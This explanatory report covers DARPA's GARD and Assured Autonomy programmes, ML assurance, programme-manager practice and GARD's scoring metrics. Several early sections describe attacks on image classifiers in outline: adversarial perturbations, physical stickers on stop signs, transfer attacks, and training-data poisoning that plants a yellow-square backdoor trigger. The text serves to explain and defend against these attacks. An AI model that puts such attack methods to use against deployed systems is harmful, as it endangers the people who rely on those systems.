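# DARPA's programmes on robust and assured AI: GARD, Assured Autonomy and their successors

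## What problems were GARD and Assured Autonomy set up to solve?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Department of Defense agency that funds high-risk research into new technology. The department created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. It has funded work on the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft, as well as on telepathy and a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam. DARPA runs no research laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 programme managers oversaw a budget of roughly $3 billion a year, spent mainly through contracts with companies, universities, non-profit organisations and federal laboratories. The work is divided into programmes of fixed length. A programme manager on a short appointment conceives, plans and oversees each one,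 according to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*.

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017 and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. Both programmes dealt with weaknesses of machine learning, in which software's behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. GARD addressed the problem that people can deliberately fool such software. Assured Autonomy was set up because engineers had no accepted way to show that a machine containing such software was safe, even when nobody was trying to fool it.

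### Deception by an opponent

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, gave the example of a visually altered stop sign. A human driver would still have recognised it easily, but a self-driving car's machine-learning software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A car acting on that output would accelerate through the junction.

The altered sign is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. Suppose that a model f takes an input x, such as the list of numbers that record the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns a label f(x), which is correct. The attacker looks for a change d such that

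f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the largest size allowed, usually small enough that a person would give both images the same label. There are several ways to measure size, including the largest change to any single pixel and the number of pixels that change. The choice matters because a faint pattern spread over the whole image is tiny by the largest-change measure and enormous by the pixel count, while the reverse is true of a sticker.

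A toy model shows why changes too faint to notice can matter. The model multiplies each of an image's n pixel values by a weight of either +w or −w, adds up the results, and chooses a label by whether the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every value by e in whichever direction lowers the total, which then falls by n·w·e. Random noise that shifts each value by e up or down mostly cancels out, and typically moves the total by only about √n·w·e. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so the attacker's effect is nearly 400 times the typical effect of noise of the same strength. Real neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but an attacker may still be able to reliably produce inputs that most models of noise treat as improbable enough for an engineer to ignore. DARPA gave this difference between random noise and deliberate attack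 as its reason for leaving general robustness to noise out of GARD. It did so in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the programme's Broad Agency Announcement (BAA), which is the public document that states a programme's aims, structure and measures and invites proposals.

The most promising defence at the time was adversarial training. For each training image, the developer searches for a damaging change d within the size limit and trains the model to label x + d correctly. DARPA saw an advantage in this method because it aims to work against any attack algorithm that produces changes within that limit. But the agency also noted that training was slow and protected only against changes that were small by the measure the developer had picked in advance. For example, a model that withstands faint patterns may still mislabel an image when a sticker is added.

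Besides altering the image file a model is given at the time of use, an opponent can mount a deception attack on its training data, which is called poisoning. An attacker might slip in photographs of stop signs that carry a small yellow square, labelled as speed limits. The finished model then works normally until someone puts a yellow square on a real stop sign. This kind of hidden trigger is called a backdoor. In a physical attack, the opponent changes the object rather than the data, for example by putting stickers on a street sign. This is harder, because the stickers have to work at different distances and in different light. But DARPA considered physical attacks of prime importance to real systems, because they bypass any defence that protects only data already inside the machine.

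Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has the full details of the model, including all its weights, and can calculate which changes to the input move the output most.
- In a black-box attack the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.
- In a transfer attack, which DARPA also called a blind attack, the attacker knows little about the model and cannot query it. The usual method is to build adversarial examples against a substitute model and count on the target making the same mistakes.

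Researchers had rarely considered transfer attacks, in DARPA's judgement, though such attacks undo any defence that consists only of keeping the model secret.

This makes defences hard to test. A defender who calls a model robust is making a claim about every change d within the limit, but a test can try only some of them. A model's accuracy under one attack is therefore only an upper bound on its accuracy under the best attack, which can be much lower. For example, a defence might blur each image before the model classifies it. Blurring may remove the fine patterns that attackers computed against the undefended model, so the defence does very well when tested on those patterns. But an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation and search for a pattern that survives it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it targets is called an adaptive attack. Tests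 without adaptive attacks show only that the defence stops attacks that were designed without knowledge of it.

A real opponent may seldom know so much, so tests with adaptive attacks may be too harsh for some uses. In those cases, the protection comes from keeping the defence secret, and the defender needs evidence that the secret will keep, which is different from evidence that the model is robust. The field's history is also a reason to keep the tests strict. DARPA described an arms race in which researchers published a defence, others published an attack that got past it, and pessimism grew about whether defenders could ever catch up. When it announced GARD, DARPA said that existing defences had targeted specific attacks and failed outside their design parameters. On the programme's web page, *GARD*, the agency also said that common measures of robustness might have little to do with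 security.

GARD was meant to produce a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for judging those defences in realistic scenarios. The word "guaranteeing" in its name was bold, since DARPA itself acknowledged theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks, the kind of model used in most advanced systems, were inevitable.

### Safety without an opponent

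Assured Autonomy was set up to address the difficulty of assuring the safety of systems that use machine learning. In *Assured Autonomy*, a slide presentation to prospective bidders, programme manager Sandeep Neema (2017) compared two brake-by-wire systems, in which an electronic signal operates the brakes. In the manual version, the driver presses a pedal, and engineers can write down what the controller should do for each signal and check that it does it. The automated version brakes by itself to avoid collisions, using a camera, a trained neural network to interpret the picture, and a controller that learns how the vehicle responds. According to Neema, engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual system but not for the automated one.

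To get a safety-critical machine approved, people usually specify what it must do, build it by a rigorous process, and demonstrate that it complies. Neema, whom DARPA (2017) quoted in announcing the programme, said that the standards behind this process had developed mainly around systems with a human in the loop. The standards were also based on the assumption that a machine does not keep learning after deployment. A learning-enabled component is a part of a machine whose behaviour came from data, such as a neural network that processes camera images. It does not fit the usual process for two reasons. First, no engineer wrote down what an obstacle looks like, so the software contains no rule that an inspector can compare with the requirement. Second, if the component continues to learn, the machine in use a year later will differ from the one that was tested.

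A manufacturer can remove the problem of continued learning by freezing the network before sale, but the network will still lack a specification and may still encounter unfamiliar situations. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) observed in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that there are so many possible situations that such a system will probably have to act in some it has never experienced. They noted that accuracy on a held-out test set can give false confidence, because this kind of test assumes that most future data will resemble the data already collected.

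Developers of self-driving cars had considered a test called "equivalent levels of safety", which would count accidents per mile and accept the machine if it did at least as well as the human-driven vehicle it replaced. If the true rate of fatal crashes is p per mile, the chance of covering n miles without one is about e^(−pn), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. That chance drops below 5% only when n exceeds roughly 3/p. For a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is near the figure for American drivers, the car needs about 300 million miles without a death just to support the claim that it is no worse. Showing that it is somewhat better takes far longer, because the two rates are similar and hard to tell apart. Neema cited an estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion from a 2016 report by the research organisation RAND. Any substantial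 change to the learned component would also call the earlier mileage into question. Simulation cuts the number of physical trials, but DARPA considered it weak evidence about the rare, catastrophic events that matter most.

Engineers already had other tools for conventional machines, and Assured Autonomy set out to extend three of them to machines that learn.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. For example, a proof could show that a car stops short of an obstacle from any speed up to 50 km/h and any distance over 40 metres. The proof covers untested cases, but the number of states to consider grows very rapidly with the system's complexity. In 2017, Neema's summary of current capability listed nothing for learning-enabled components.

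A runtime monitor is software that checks a system while it operates and signals when the assumptions the system relies on no longer hold. For example, it might detect that a car's camera images no longer resemble anything in the training data, so that the car can slow down or hand over control.

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A broad claim ("the car avoids collisions") rests on narrower ones ("the brakes respond in time", "the camera detects obstacles"), and each of those rests on proofs, test results or other engineering data.

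Neema proposed treating some of this evidence as conditional for machines that learn. For example, a proof about the brakes might hold only while the road is dry and visibility is good. A monitor would track those conditions, and the assurance case would change when they did. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls this continual assurance. Safety is provisionally assured at the design stage, and that assurance is then constantly monitored, updated and evaluated during operation as the machine and its surroundings change.

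### Why the two problems differ

GARD dealt with deliberate attacks, while Assured Autonomy dealt with environments that nobody can fully describe in advance. These problems require different evidence. In an unpredictable environment, a failure may be tolerable if it is rare enough, and the engineer's main worry is that conditions will change and make it common. An attacker chooses the input, so one failure that the attacker can find and repeat is enough for an attack, however rarely it would occur naturally. Driving a million miles in rain without incident is therefore little evidence that a network can resist stickers placed on signs to fool it, and a network that resists them may still be useless in fog.

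DARPA did not fully separate the two. Neema described the goal of Assured Autonomy as guaranteeing safety "in adversarial environments", and his example was an unmanned ship trailing a vessel that tries to get away. The mathematics also overlaps. A proof that f(x + d) = f(x) for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ e rules out adversarial examples within e of x, and it applies equally to changes caused by a dirty lens. The proof does not establish whether the changes that occur in practice, malicious or accidental, will stay within e.

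### The programmes by date

DARPA's later programmes took up parts of both problems. DARPA (2022) argued that learned models lack transparency and robustness, while systems built on explicit logic can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty, and it launched ANSR to combine them. DARPA's *CLARA* describes a similar combination, with logical proofs as the basis for checking the whole. DARPA (2024) presented AIQ as a search for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. SABER again dealt with opponents, this time on the battlefield, and DARPA restricted it to models that interpret data, which it expected to be widespread in military systems soon. AIxCC differed from the other programmes in using AI to protect other software, as GovCon Wire's *Diving Into 3 Key DARPA AI Programs* reports. AI Forge, which DARPA developed jointly with the US National Science Foundation,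 covers frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. Its research agenda grew out of a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies, according to DARPA (2026).

| Programme | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | August 2017 (announcement) | Provide continuing evidence that machines with learning-enabled components are safe |
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) | February 2019 (BAA) | Develop and test defences against broad classes of deception attack |
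| ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) | June 2022 (call for proposals) | Combine learning with symbolic reasoning to make autonomous systems trustworthy |
| AIxCC (AI Cyber Challenge) | 2023 (announcement) | Hold a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in critical software |
| AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) | May 2024 (announcement) | Find mathematical guarantees of when an AI system will or will not show a capability |
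| SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | Fiscal year 2025 (BAA) | Assess how well AI-enabled battlefield systems withstand attack |
| CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) | February 2026 (call for proposals) | Build high-assurance AI by tightly integrating learned models with automated reasoning |
| AI Forge | 2026 (workshop in January, research challenges in June) | Fund university-led work with frontier AI companies on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness |

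## How does a programme manager run a DARPA programme?

DARPA hires its programme managers from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for three to five years. In that time a manager has to find a problem, persuade the agency to fund work on it, choose research teams, supervise them, and look for someone to use the results.

Most public funders of research give their staff less power than DARPA does. At the US National Institutes of Health, for example, scientists propose the projects and outside experts score them. In *ARPA*, a slide presentation on DARPA's approach, Fuchs (2019) separated two choices a funder has to make: whether ideas come from researchers or from the funder's mission, and whether researchers or the funder's staff direct funded projects. DARPA starts from its mission and gives its managers a large say in how the work proceeds.

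### From an idea to a public call

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, drew up a list of questions that anyone proposing a programme should be able to answer. Managers still use it. A manager takes the answers to the director of one of DARPA's technical offices and then to the director of the agency, and needs the approval of both before DARPA publishes a BAA. GARD belonged to the Information Innovation Office, which covers computing, and its programme manager at the time of the BAA was Hava Siegelmann. A BAA is written for bidders rather than for the agency's director, but DARPA answered most of Heilmeier's questions in it:

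- *What are you trying to do, in plain language?* Make machine learning hard to fool, through better theory, broader defences and a realistic testbed.
- *How do people do it now, and what are the limits?* Besides defending against one attack at a time, researchers had worked mainly on still images, often with datasets too simple to test a large system, and they often assumed that the attacker had unlimited computing power.
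- *What is new, and why should it succeed?* Every team had to defend models that process images and also models that process sound or video. Later phases would add machines with several sensors, and defences that adapt to an attack or collect more data when they need it. DARPA also suggested borrowing from biology, where several mechanisms often protect an organism at once, as in the immune system.
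- *Who cares?* Anyone who depends on machine learning in an advanced system. DARPA excluded military datasets from GARD. Bruce Draper, who later managed the programme, explained the interest in civilian technology in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, a podcast interview. An opponent who could make privately owned self-driving cars crash all over a city, he said, could paralyse it without attacking a single military target.
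- *What are the risks?* The largest was that there might be no general defence to find. A more practical risk was that GARD relied on attacks that other people had published, and nobody had yet published a physical attack on a system that processes sound. DARPA promised to renegotiate the work if published attacks ran short.
- *What will it cost?* DARPA set no amount for individual awards. They would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available.
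- *How long will it take?* Four years, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months.
- *What are the midterm and final exams?* Two reviews a year, with the main ones towards the end of each phase, and numerical targets that rose from phase to phase.

The answer about why the work should succeed is the least detailed, because DARPA left most of that argument to the bidders. It asked them a shortened version of the same questions (what they were attempting, the limits of existing methods, what was new, and which milestones they would reach) and wanted preliminary results or other evidence that their approach might work. This is reasonable when a manager knows which problem matters but not which method will solve it. However, it also lets DARPA set a programme's deadlines and targets before anybody has made a convincing case that the targets can be met.

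### Choosing the teams

DARPA published the BAA on 12 February 2019, six days after a meeting for prospective bidders. Proposals were due by 11 April and could be up to 25 pages long, with costs in a separate volume. Bidders could first send a summary of no more than five pages. DARPA would reply that it was interested, or explain why it was not, but a discouraged bidder could still submit a full proposal.

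DARPA judged proposals on scientific and technical merit, contribution to its mission, and realistic costs, in descending order of importance. It did not intend to rank the proposals against each other, since the bidders would not all be offering to do the same work. It could ask outside experts for advice. A favourable assessment did not entitle a bidder to an award, and the agency could fund all, some, one or none of the proposals, or only part of one.

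This discretion matters most when good proposals resemble each other. Suppose the three highest-scoring proposals all speed up adversarial training in similar ways, while the fourth tries something different. A funder that has money for three and must follow the ranking will fund three versions of one idea. A manager with discretion can replace the weakest of those three with the fourth.

DARPA's conflict-of-interest rules did not allow a company that helped manage its programmes to do research in them at the same time, or a GARD research team to also build the testbed.

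Draper said that GARD had about 15 partners, most of them universities. SRI, a non-profit research institute in California, received $2.02 million for its project in Assured Autonomy, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy*. That is enough to pay a small group of researchers for a few years. Other performers may have received much more or much less.

### Supervising the work

Every GARD team had to speak to the programme manager and send a financial report every month, send a technical report every quarter, and hand over its source code. DARPA told bidders to budget for travel to two review meetings a year, each lasting three or four days and held alternately near Washington and in San Francisco. This is a lot of contact with a funder for a university group used to ordinary grants.

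This regular contact is partly monitoring, but it also helps the manager connect people. A manager who hears from 15 teams every month may notice that two of them are stuck on the same problem, or that one has already built what another needs, well before either publishes anything. DARPA made some of this exchange compulsory in GARD, where the teams working on theory had to explain their results to the other teams. Fuchs has called DARPA's role in technology development "embedded network governance", meaning that the manager works inside a network of researchers and influences which of them work together and on what.

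The manager also has a say in which teams continue. DARPA reserved the right to award GARD contracts that covered the first phase and included options for later phases at prices agreed in advance. At the end of the phase, DARPA could take up the option or let it lapse. Letting it lapse is much easier than cancelling a contract halfway through, because the agency does not have to show that the team failed to deliver what it promised.

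Such frequent checks are in tension with the kind of research that DARPA wants. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, which Congress created in 2007 to apply DARPA's methods to energy technology. It drew on the economist Gustavo Manso's distinction between improving a known technology and exploring for a new one. Short-term rewards and strict rules for ending failures suit improvement, while exploration needs tolerance of early failure and a long time horizon.

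DARPA excluded incremental research from GARD, yet it planned to evaluate the teams about every six months. In the first year, a team with an original idea might well score below one that had refined adversarial training. DARPA said it would consider each hit or missed target in context, including the type of attack and the computing power the defence used. The manager therefore had to judge whether a poor score meant a bad idea or an unfinished one.

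### How well does this way of funding work?

DARPA's reputation rests largely on famous successes such as the internet and GPS. A list of successes does not show how often the method fails, and people tend to exaggerate the stories when they retell them. When the Open Source Initiative interviewer asked what DARPA had done recently, Draper named mRNA vaccines and said that the vaccine maker Moderna had started as a DARPA spin-off. In fact, a venture capital firm launched Moderna in 2010, and DARPA began funding its work three years later, though that funding may well have been important.

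A fairer test would include forgotten projects and compare the manager's choices with those of a conventional panel. This comparison is usually impossible at DARPA, because its managers do not have to collect outside reviews. ARPA-E managers also choose projects at their discretion, but their agency collects outside experts' scores for every full proposal. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used these scores to work out which projects a panel would have funded. They had data on 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%, and on 165 completed projects that cost the agency $393 million.

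The study ranked all the proposals in each programme by average score and drew a line at the number the manager had funded. In a programme on batteries for electric vehicles, for example, the manager funded nine of 74 proposals, so the line fell under the ninth. A strict ranking would have rejected any funded proposal below the line. Of the completed projects, 55% fell below it.

The managers still took the reviewers' scores into account. If selection had been unrelated to scores, about 69% of the projects would have come from below the line. On the reviewers' five-point scale, each extra point in a proposal's average score was associated with a 19-percentage-point increase in its chance of selection, compared with 47 percentage points if managers had followed the ranking. Among proposals with the same average, managers tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about, although this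 result weakened when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. Having an enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, even if another was hostile, because the low score had little effect once the high one was taken into account.

To assess how well the managers chose projects, Goldstein and Kearney looked for publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. Three quarters of the projects produced at least one of these, and the projects that a ranking would have rejected did as well on average as the rest.

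This is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. The managers may have seen merit that the reviewers missed, or the scores may predict later success so poorly that overriding them in almost any way, even by drawing lots, would have done no harm. Telling these apart would require knowing how the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down would have performed, and ARPA-E never funded those. The outcomes were also short-term, whereas ARPA-E aims to change energy technology over decades.

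Part of the case for letting managers choose projects is that reviewers' scores are a weak guide to results. Goldstein and Kearney described two analyses of the same National Institutes of Health grants. Li and Agha found that proposals with better scores yielded more publications and citations, but Fang and colleagues found that scores predicted performance only among the very best proposals. Other researchers had found that reviewers marked down novel ideas. Because panels are not neutral, a manager who departs from their scores does not necessarily put public money at greater risk.

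Still, one person's blind spots can shape a whole programme. ARPA-E's director formally selects the projects, but staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the director nearly always followed the manager's recommendation. Colleagues provide a check earlier, when a manager proposes a programme. Several former managers told the National Academies that the worst thing that could happen to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. More layers of approval would be another safeguard, but they would probably bring back the caution that ARPA-E was created to avoid. *Building a Culture of Risk Taking* (Gerbi, 2023) described the agency's flat structure as essential to its ability to fund risky research.

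*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E staff often changed projects after selection, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. The managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have hurt the results.

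Most of the changes seem to have adjusted projects rather than ended them. Among the 165 completed projects in the 2024 paper, the average length grew from 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. The National Academies noted that the law that created ARPA-E requires managers to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Yet by early 2014 the agency had terminated only 18 of 362 projects, about 5%, according to its acting director, Cheryl Martin, in Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*.

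The final share must have been somewhat higher, since some of those projects were still running. But 5% is low for an agency that set out to take big risks. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reported that people expected the agency's projects to fail more often than those of the energy department's other research programmes. Either the projects were less risky than advertised, or managers rescued many of them, or managers were reluctant to end work they had chosen themselves. The threat of termination may also have been enough to keep teams on course.

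How far this carries over to GARD depends on how well a manager can measure progress. The battery programme aimed for more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram at $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200. A battery that meets those targets in a laboratory may still be hard to manufacture, but no opponent is trying to reduce its capacity. A defence against deception can score well and then fail a month later because somebody has published a better attack. A manager who moves money towards the teams with the best scores could therefore reward a defence that is merely the hardest to break with current methods.

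### When the manager leaves

GARD was due to run for four years from December 2019, so its planned end was almost five years after the BAA, and designing the programme had taken time before that. A manager appointed for three to five years was therefore unlikely to see all of it. Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, succeeded Siegelmann at GARD, and William Martin later took over Assured Autonomy from Neema.

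In GARD's case the emphasis also seems to have changed. In the 2019 BAA, when Siegelmann was manager, DARPA put a theoretical foundation first among the programme's aims and hoped for a new generation of defences "beyond current mathematical and algorithmic thinking". Several years later, after the release of ChatGPT, Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think anyone could devise a defence that stayed perfect forever. He compared the problem to conventional cybersecurity, in which attackers and defenders take turns getting ahead. He wanted developers to have the best defences known at the time, and a quick way to get better ones when they appeared.

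The change of manager may explain part of this, but not all of it. Siegelmann had already asked for an open-source testbed and a library of attacks and defences in the BAA, and any manager near the end of a programme will talk more about what the teams have built than about the theory they had hoped for. The results by then may also have lowered expectations. But Draper's research had included evaluating face recognition, so he plausibly saw more value in the testing tools than another manager would have.

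A departing manager takes along knowledge that is mostly unwritten. It includes why some teams won awards over others, which milestones were serious and which were optimistic, and who in the armed forces had shown an interest. The new manager inherits contracts with teams that a predecessor chose. The contracts, the performers and the government evaluator provide some continuity, but they cannot replace all of the departing manager's knowledge.

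DARPA accepts the loss because it expects turnover to have benefits. New managers bring recent technical knowledge. Goldstein and Kearney noted that ARPA-E's managers, who serve three-year terms, have no career at the agency to protect and so no reason to build a record of safe choices. A successor may also find it easier to stop a disappointing project because they never argued for it. Turnover mainly harms work that needs patient supervision by the same manager for longer than one appointment. Developing a theory of why neural networks can be fooled might be an example.

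### Finding someone to use the results

DARPA does not usually maintain or operate what its programmes produce, so a manager has to arrange a transition, the handover of results to an organisation that will. DARPA considered this when choosing GARD's teams. The teams would own the software they wrote, but DARPA wanted at least the right to use it for government purposes and would consider any restrictions that might hinder a transition. It expected the testbed to be open source, usable by other organisations, and ready for transition by the last phase.

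A programme manager will find it harder to find a willing recipient for the research than to arrange a licence. Draper thought that Silicon Valley had done little work on defences because most uses of AI at the time, such as recommending films, were not critical to safety in the way that brakes are. That was a good reason for the government to pay for the research, but it also suggested that companies would be slow to adopt the results, since there were not yet many of the customers who would need them most.

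ARPA-E has tried to address this problem by making every team prepare a plan for bringing its technology to market, with help from specialist staff. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, counted 177 projects that had attracted private investment by March 2021, out of more than 1,000 that the agency had funded. Those 177 had raised over $4.9 billion, compared with the $2.6 billion that ARPA-E had spent on all its projects. More than four in five projects had attracted no private investment, though some were too recent to have done so and others may have produced useful knowledge without a product. It is also unclear how much the successful projects would have raised without ARPA-E.

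Draper planned for GARD to give developers free software rather than to found companies, so it did not have to find a single buyer. A community of outside researchers would supply new defences, and each one could reach everyone who used the software. But this kind of software quickly becomes less useful as attacks improve, so somebody would have to keep adding new attacks and defences after the performers' contracts ended.

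## How was GARD organised, and how were its defences to be scored?

In the 2019 BAA, DARPA divided GARD's work into two technical areas, which it would contract separately. It expected to pay several teams for theory and defences, and a single team for evaluation. The evaluation team was responsible for adding newly published attacks to GARD's software while the programme was running, and could not also take part in the programme's research.

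### Researchers and evaluators

Teams working on theory had to make progress in every phase on at least one of four problems: measuring robustness, finding out what makes a model vulnerable, working out which situations a defender can hope to protect, and calculating the trade-offs of that protection. They had to show it mainly in papers, at least one of which had to deal with the kind of situation used in GARD's tests. Trying their ideas on the testbed was optional.

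DARPA called the development of defences "the heart of the GARD program". Bidders could offer theory, defences or both. Teams developing defences had to cover images and either sound or video, and protect models against altered inputs, poisoned training data, or both. Their defences also had to work for tasks beyond labelling pictures, such as finding where an object is in a scene or predicting what will happen next. DARPA asked each team to say which situations its method could handle and where it would fail.

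The evaluation team had to build the testbed, add published attacks to it, and implement the best-known existing defence as a baseline for comparing new ones. A separate government evaluator, which DARPA did not recruit through the BAA, decided what the tests would be. For instance, the government evaluator might specify that an attacker has stuck printed patches on objects in a street and that the model has to find the cars. The evaluation team would supply the patches and the baseline defence, a research team would supply its own defence, and the government evaluator would run the test on the testbed.

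An organisation could bid for both research and evaluation but could not win both, because DARPA wanted objective results. Separating the two matters because a defence's score depends on how hard the tester tries to break it. A team that spends a year building a defence and a week attacking it can honestly report a high score, because a week was too short to find an attack that works.

People who are good at breaking defences often build them too, but under this rule a university that won a research contract could not lend those people to the evaluation team. DARPA still gave the researchers some influence. It invited every team to suggest scenarios, though the government evaluator designed each one, and it wanted the testbed to include measures of robustness that the theory teams had devised.

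### Who took part

The research teams took quite different approaches. One team, led by Intel with the Georgia Institute of Technology, planned to protect object detection by using coherence in space, time and meaning, because a deception in one part of a scene often doesn't fit with the rest. If a model detects a stop sign in 20 successive frames of video and a bird in the next, the bird is probably a mistake. To get round this defence, an attacker has to keep the deception consistent over time and with its surroundings.

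The University of Maryland's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures* describes a team, led by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein, that wanted to improve defences against altered inputs and poisoning, prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed, and develop the theory of why models are vulnerable. Goldstein also planned to study copyright detectors, stock-trading bots and other systems whose security, as far as he knew, nobody had examined.

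GARD funded some work that was less closely tied to any particular attack. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) came out of an agreement called "Provably Robust Deep Learning" and concerns a model's performance on the inputs it handles worst, whether or not an opponent chose them. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) deals with the guarantees possible for models that describe each input as a combination of a few basic patterns.

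Federal award records show that DARPA committed its funding in stages. HigherGov's *HR00112020009*, which reproduces one of these records, reports that the University of Southern California received $4.86 million for a project on learning robust representations. The agreement began in January 2020 with $880,000 for a 12-month base period. HigherGov's *HR00112020003* shows a similar pattern for the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, whose agreement grew from $174,000 to $3.09 million. Both institutions stayed in the programme after its first phase, and DARPA extended their agreements into 2024, a few months beyond the programme's planned end.

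DARPA (2021) credited Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with building the evaluation testbed, Armory, and its accompanying tools and data. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, supplied datasets and scenarios. It was probably the government evaluator, because DARPA had assigned scenario design to that role, although DARPA (2021) did not say so.

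### How the tests were to get harder

In the first phase, each test would use input from a single still camera, video camera or sound source. DARPA told teams to prepare for image collections at least as large as ImageNet, a public set of more than a million labelled photographs. One sound task was to tell apart 20 speakers who shared a language and an accent.

The second phase would add several sensors of the same kind, such as two cameras pointing at one scene, along with backdoors and combinations of attacks. In the third phase, teams would have to combine different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a microphone, and build defences that adapt or respond during an attack.

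Extra sensors may make a system easier to defend, because a sticker that fools a camera does nothing to a depth sensor. The difficulty for GARD was partly practical. DARPA acknowledged that nobody had yet introduced attacks on several sensors at once, so it was planning tests for attacks that it expected other people to invent.

Every phase had to include at least one test in the physical world. Other tests could run entirely in software or in a simulation of a real scene. This was a sensible compromise, because printing patches and photographing them from many angles takes far longer than editing image files, but a programme that only edited files would have no evidence about physical attacks such as stickers on street signs.

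DARPA also planned to increase the attacker's knowledge. It allowed for a range of attackers throughout, but listed black-box attacks among the additions for the second phase and white-box attacks among those for the third. Researchers testing whether a defence works at all would usually start with white-box attacks, which are the hardest to stop. With those attacks left until late, a weak defence could pass two rounds of funding decisions before anyone tested it properly, but starting with them might have eliminated nearly every new idea in the first year.

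### The two scores

DARPA based its main scores on four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- N is its accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is its accuracy under attack with the baseline defence.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

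DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the accuracy that the new defence recovers with the accuracy that the baseline recovers:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model labels 90% of images correctly, and an attack reduces this to 10%. Under the same attack, the model labels 40% correctly with the baseline defence and 58% with a new one. The new defence recovers 48 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, so its DFOM is 48/80, or 0.60. The baseline recovers 30 points, so the DIBD is 48/30, or 1.6.

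DARPA wanted both scores because some situations are much harder to defend than others. A DFOM of 0.60 might be poor against faint noise but excellent against a large sticker. The DIBD partly corrects for this by dividing by the baseline's result in the same situation, so DARPA preferred it for comparing results across scenarios. DARPA gave the "Madry defense", a form of adversarial training, as an example of a baseline.

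The targets rose steeply:

| Phase | Images: DFOM above | Images: DIBD above | Sound and video: DFOM above | Sound and video: DIBD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 | 100 |

The defence in the example passes both image targets for Phase 1 but misses both for Phase 2. To pass Phase 2, it would have to raise accuracy above 70%, the level at which DIBD is 2 and DFOM is 0.75.

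The team could never pass Phase 3, because the baseline was already fairly good. A perfect defence would restore accuracy to 90%, for a DFOM of 1, but its DIBD would be only 80/30, or 2.67, below the target of 3.

A new defence's DIBD is its DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM. If no defence can have a DFOM above 1, the DIBD cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. A DIBD above 3 is therefore possible only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a DIBD above 100 only if it recovers less than 1%.

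DARPA may have expected the baselines for sound and video to be nearly useless, since researchers had done much less work on defences in those areas. But the DIBD becomes very unstable when the baseline is that weak. With N at 90% and P at 10%, a DIBD of 100 is possible only if the baseline scores below 10.8%, less than 0.8 points above P. If the evaluator tests 1,000 recordings, the typical sampling error in an accuracy near 10% is about one percentage point, which is larger than that margin, so a team could pass or fail depending on which recordings the evaluator happened to draw. If the baseline recovers nothing, the calculation requires dividing by zero.

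These targets are also hard to reconcile with the use of an independent evaluation team. A conscientious team would implement the strongest baseline it could find, which might make the Phase 3 targets impossible for anyone to meet. A programme manager could deal with this by using DARPA's freedom to consider scores in context, but a target is of limited use for deciding which teams to keep if the manager has to excuse teams for missing it.

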